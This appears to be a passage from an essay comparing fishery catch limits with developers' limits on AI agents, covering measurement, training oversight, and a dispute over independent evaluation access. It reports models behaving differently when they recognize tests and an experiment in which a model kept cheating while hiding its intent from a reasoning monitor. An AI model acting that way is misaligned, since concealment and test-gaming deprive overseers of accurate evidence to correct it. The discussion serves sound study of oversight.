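A fisheries authority can't rerun a year under different rules. If annual catches vary by about 15 percent for reasons unrelated to the rules, the authority would need 72 years with a cap and 72 without to measure the cap's effect to within a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. A developer whose agent answers half of its questions correctly could measure a change in accuracy with the same precision from 800 questions with the limit and 800 without, in perhaps a few hours. The developer can also run the agent under several limits to find the point at which substitution begins, which makes an extremal failure easier to catch.

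Developers can also intervene during training. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company tracks signs of misalignment from one training step to the next and uses them in deciding whether to continue or modify a run. A fisheries authority cannot return its fleet to the boats and habits it had a year earlier.

The advantage shrinks if the system behaves differently when tested. A fleet's catch in a trial season is real, but a model may recognize that a task is artificial. OpenAI found that models which often reason about how they are being judged respected warnings more often in actual use than in comparable tests. These tests made the models look worse than they are, but tests of another behavior could just as easily make them look better. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in use, so the tests remained informative.

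Retraining can also teach a model to hide its cheating. In an experiment Vaid cites, researchers added a monitor of a model's written reasoning to its training reward. Under strong optimization, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down that it intended to. Retraining can therefore make a cap more effective or make its failure harder to see. A developer needs evidence from outside the training signal to tell which has happened. If the model has learned to hide what it does, the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law fits better than before.

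Political pressure also affects limits on fishers and farmers more than a company's limits on its own AI agent. The economist John Boyce argued in 2004 that fishery rules persist partly because some groups gain from them, and the legal minimum allotments in American farm policy suggest similar pressures. A company that limits its agent to eight tool calls faces little such pressure. A bad cap is less likely to last there because the company pays for the wasted tokens and can change the limit quickly.

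That changes when the cap is meant to protect the public. The company is then like the fishing fleet, competing with others that would gain if it alone held back. It also controls the evidence. In December 2026, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was not giving Apollo the access it had promised for an independent evaluation. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a misrepresentation. Chen said the evaluators had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and could ask for more.

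Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, but Apollo's terms let the company withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. A public authority that capped companies' training computation would face the same difficulty. Unless the law gave it direct access, it would have to judge the cap largely from the companies' records, much as tuna scientists once relied on crews' logbooks.
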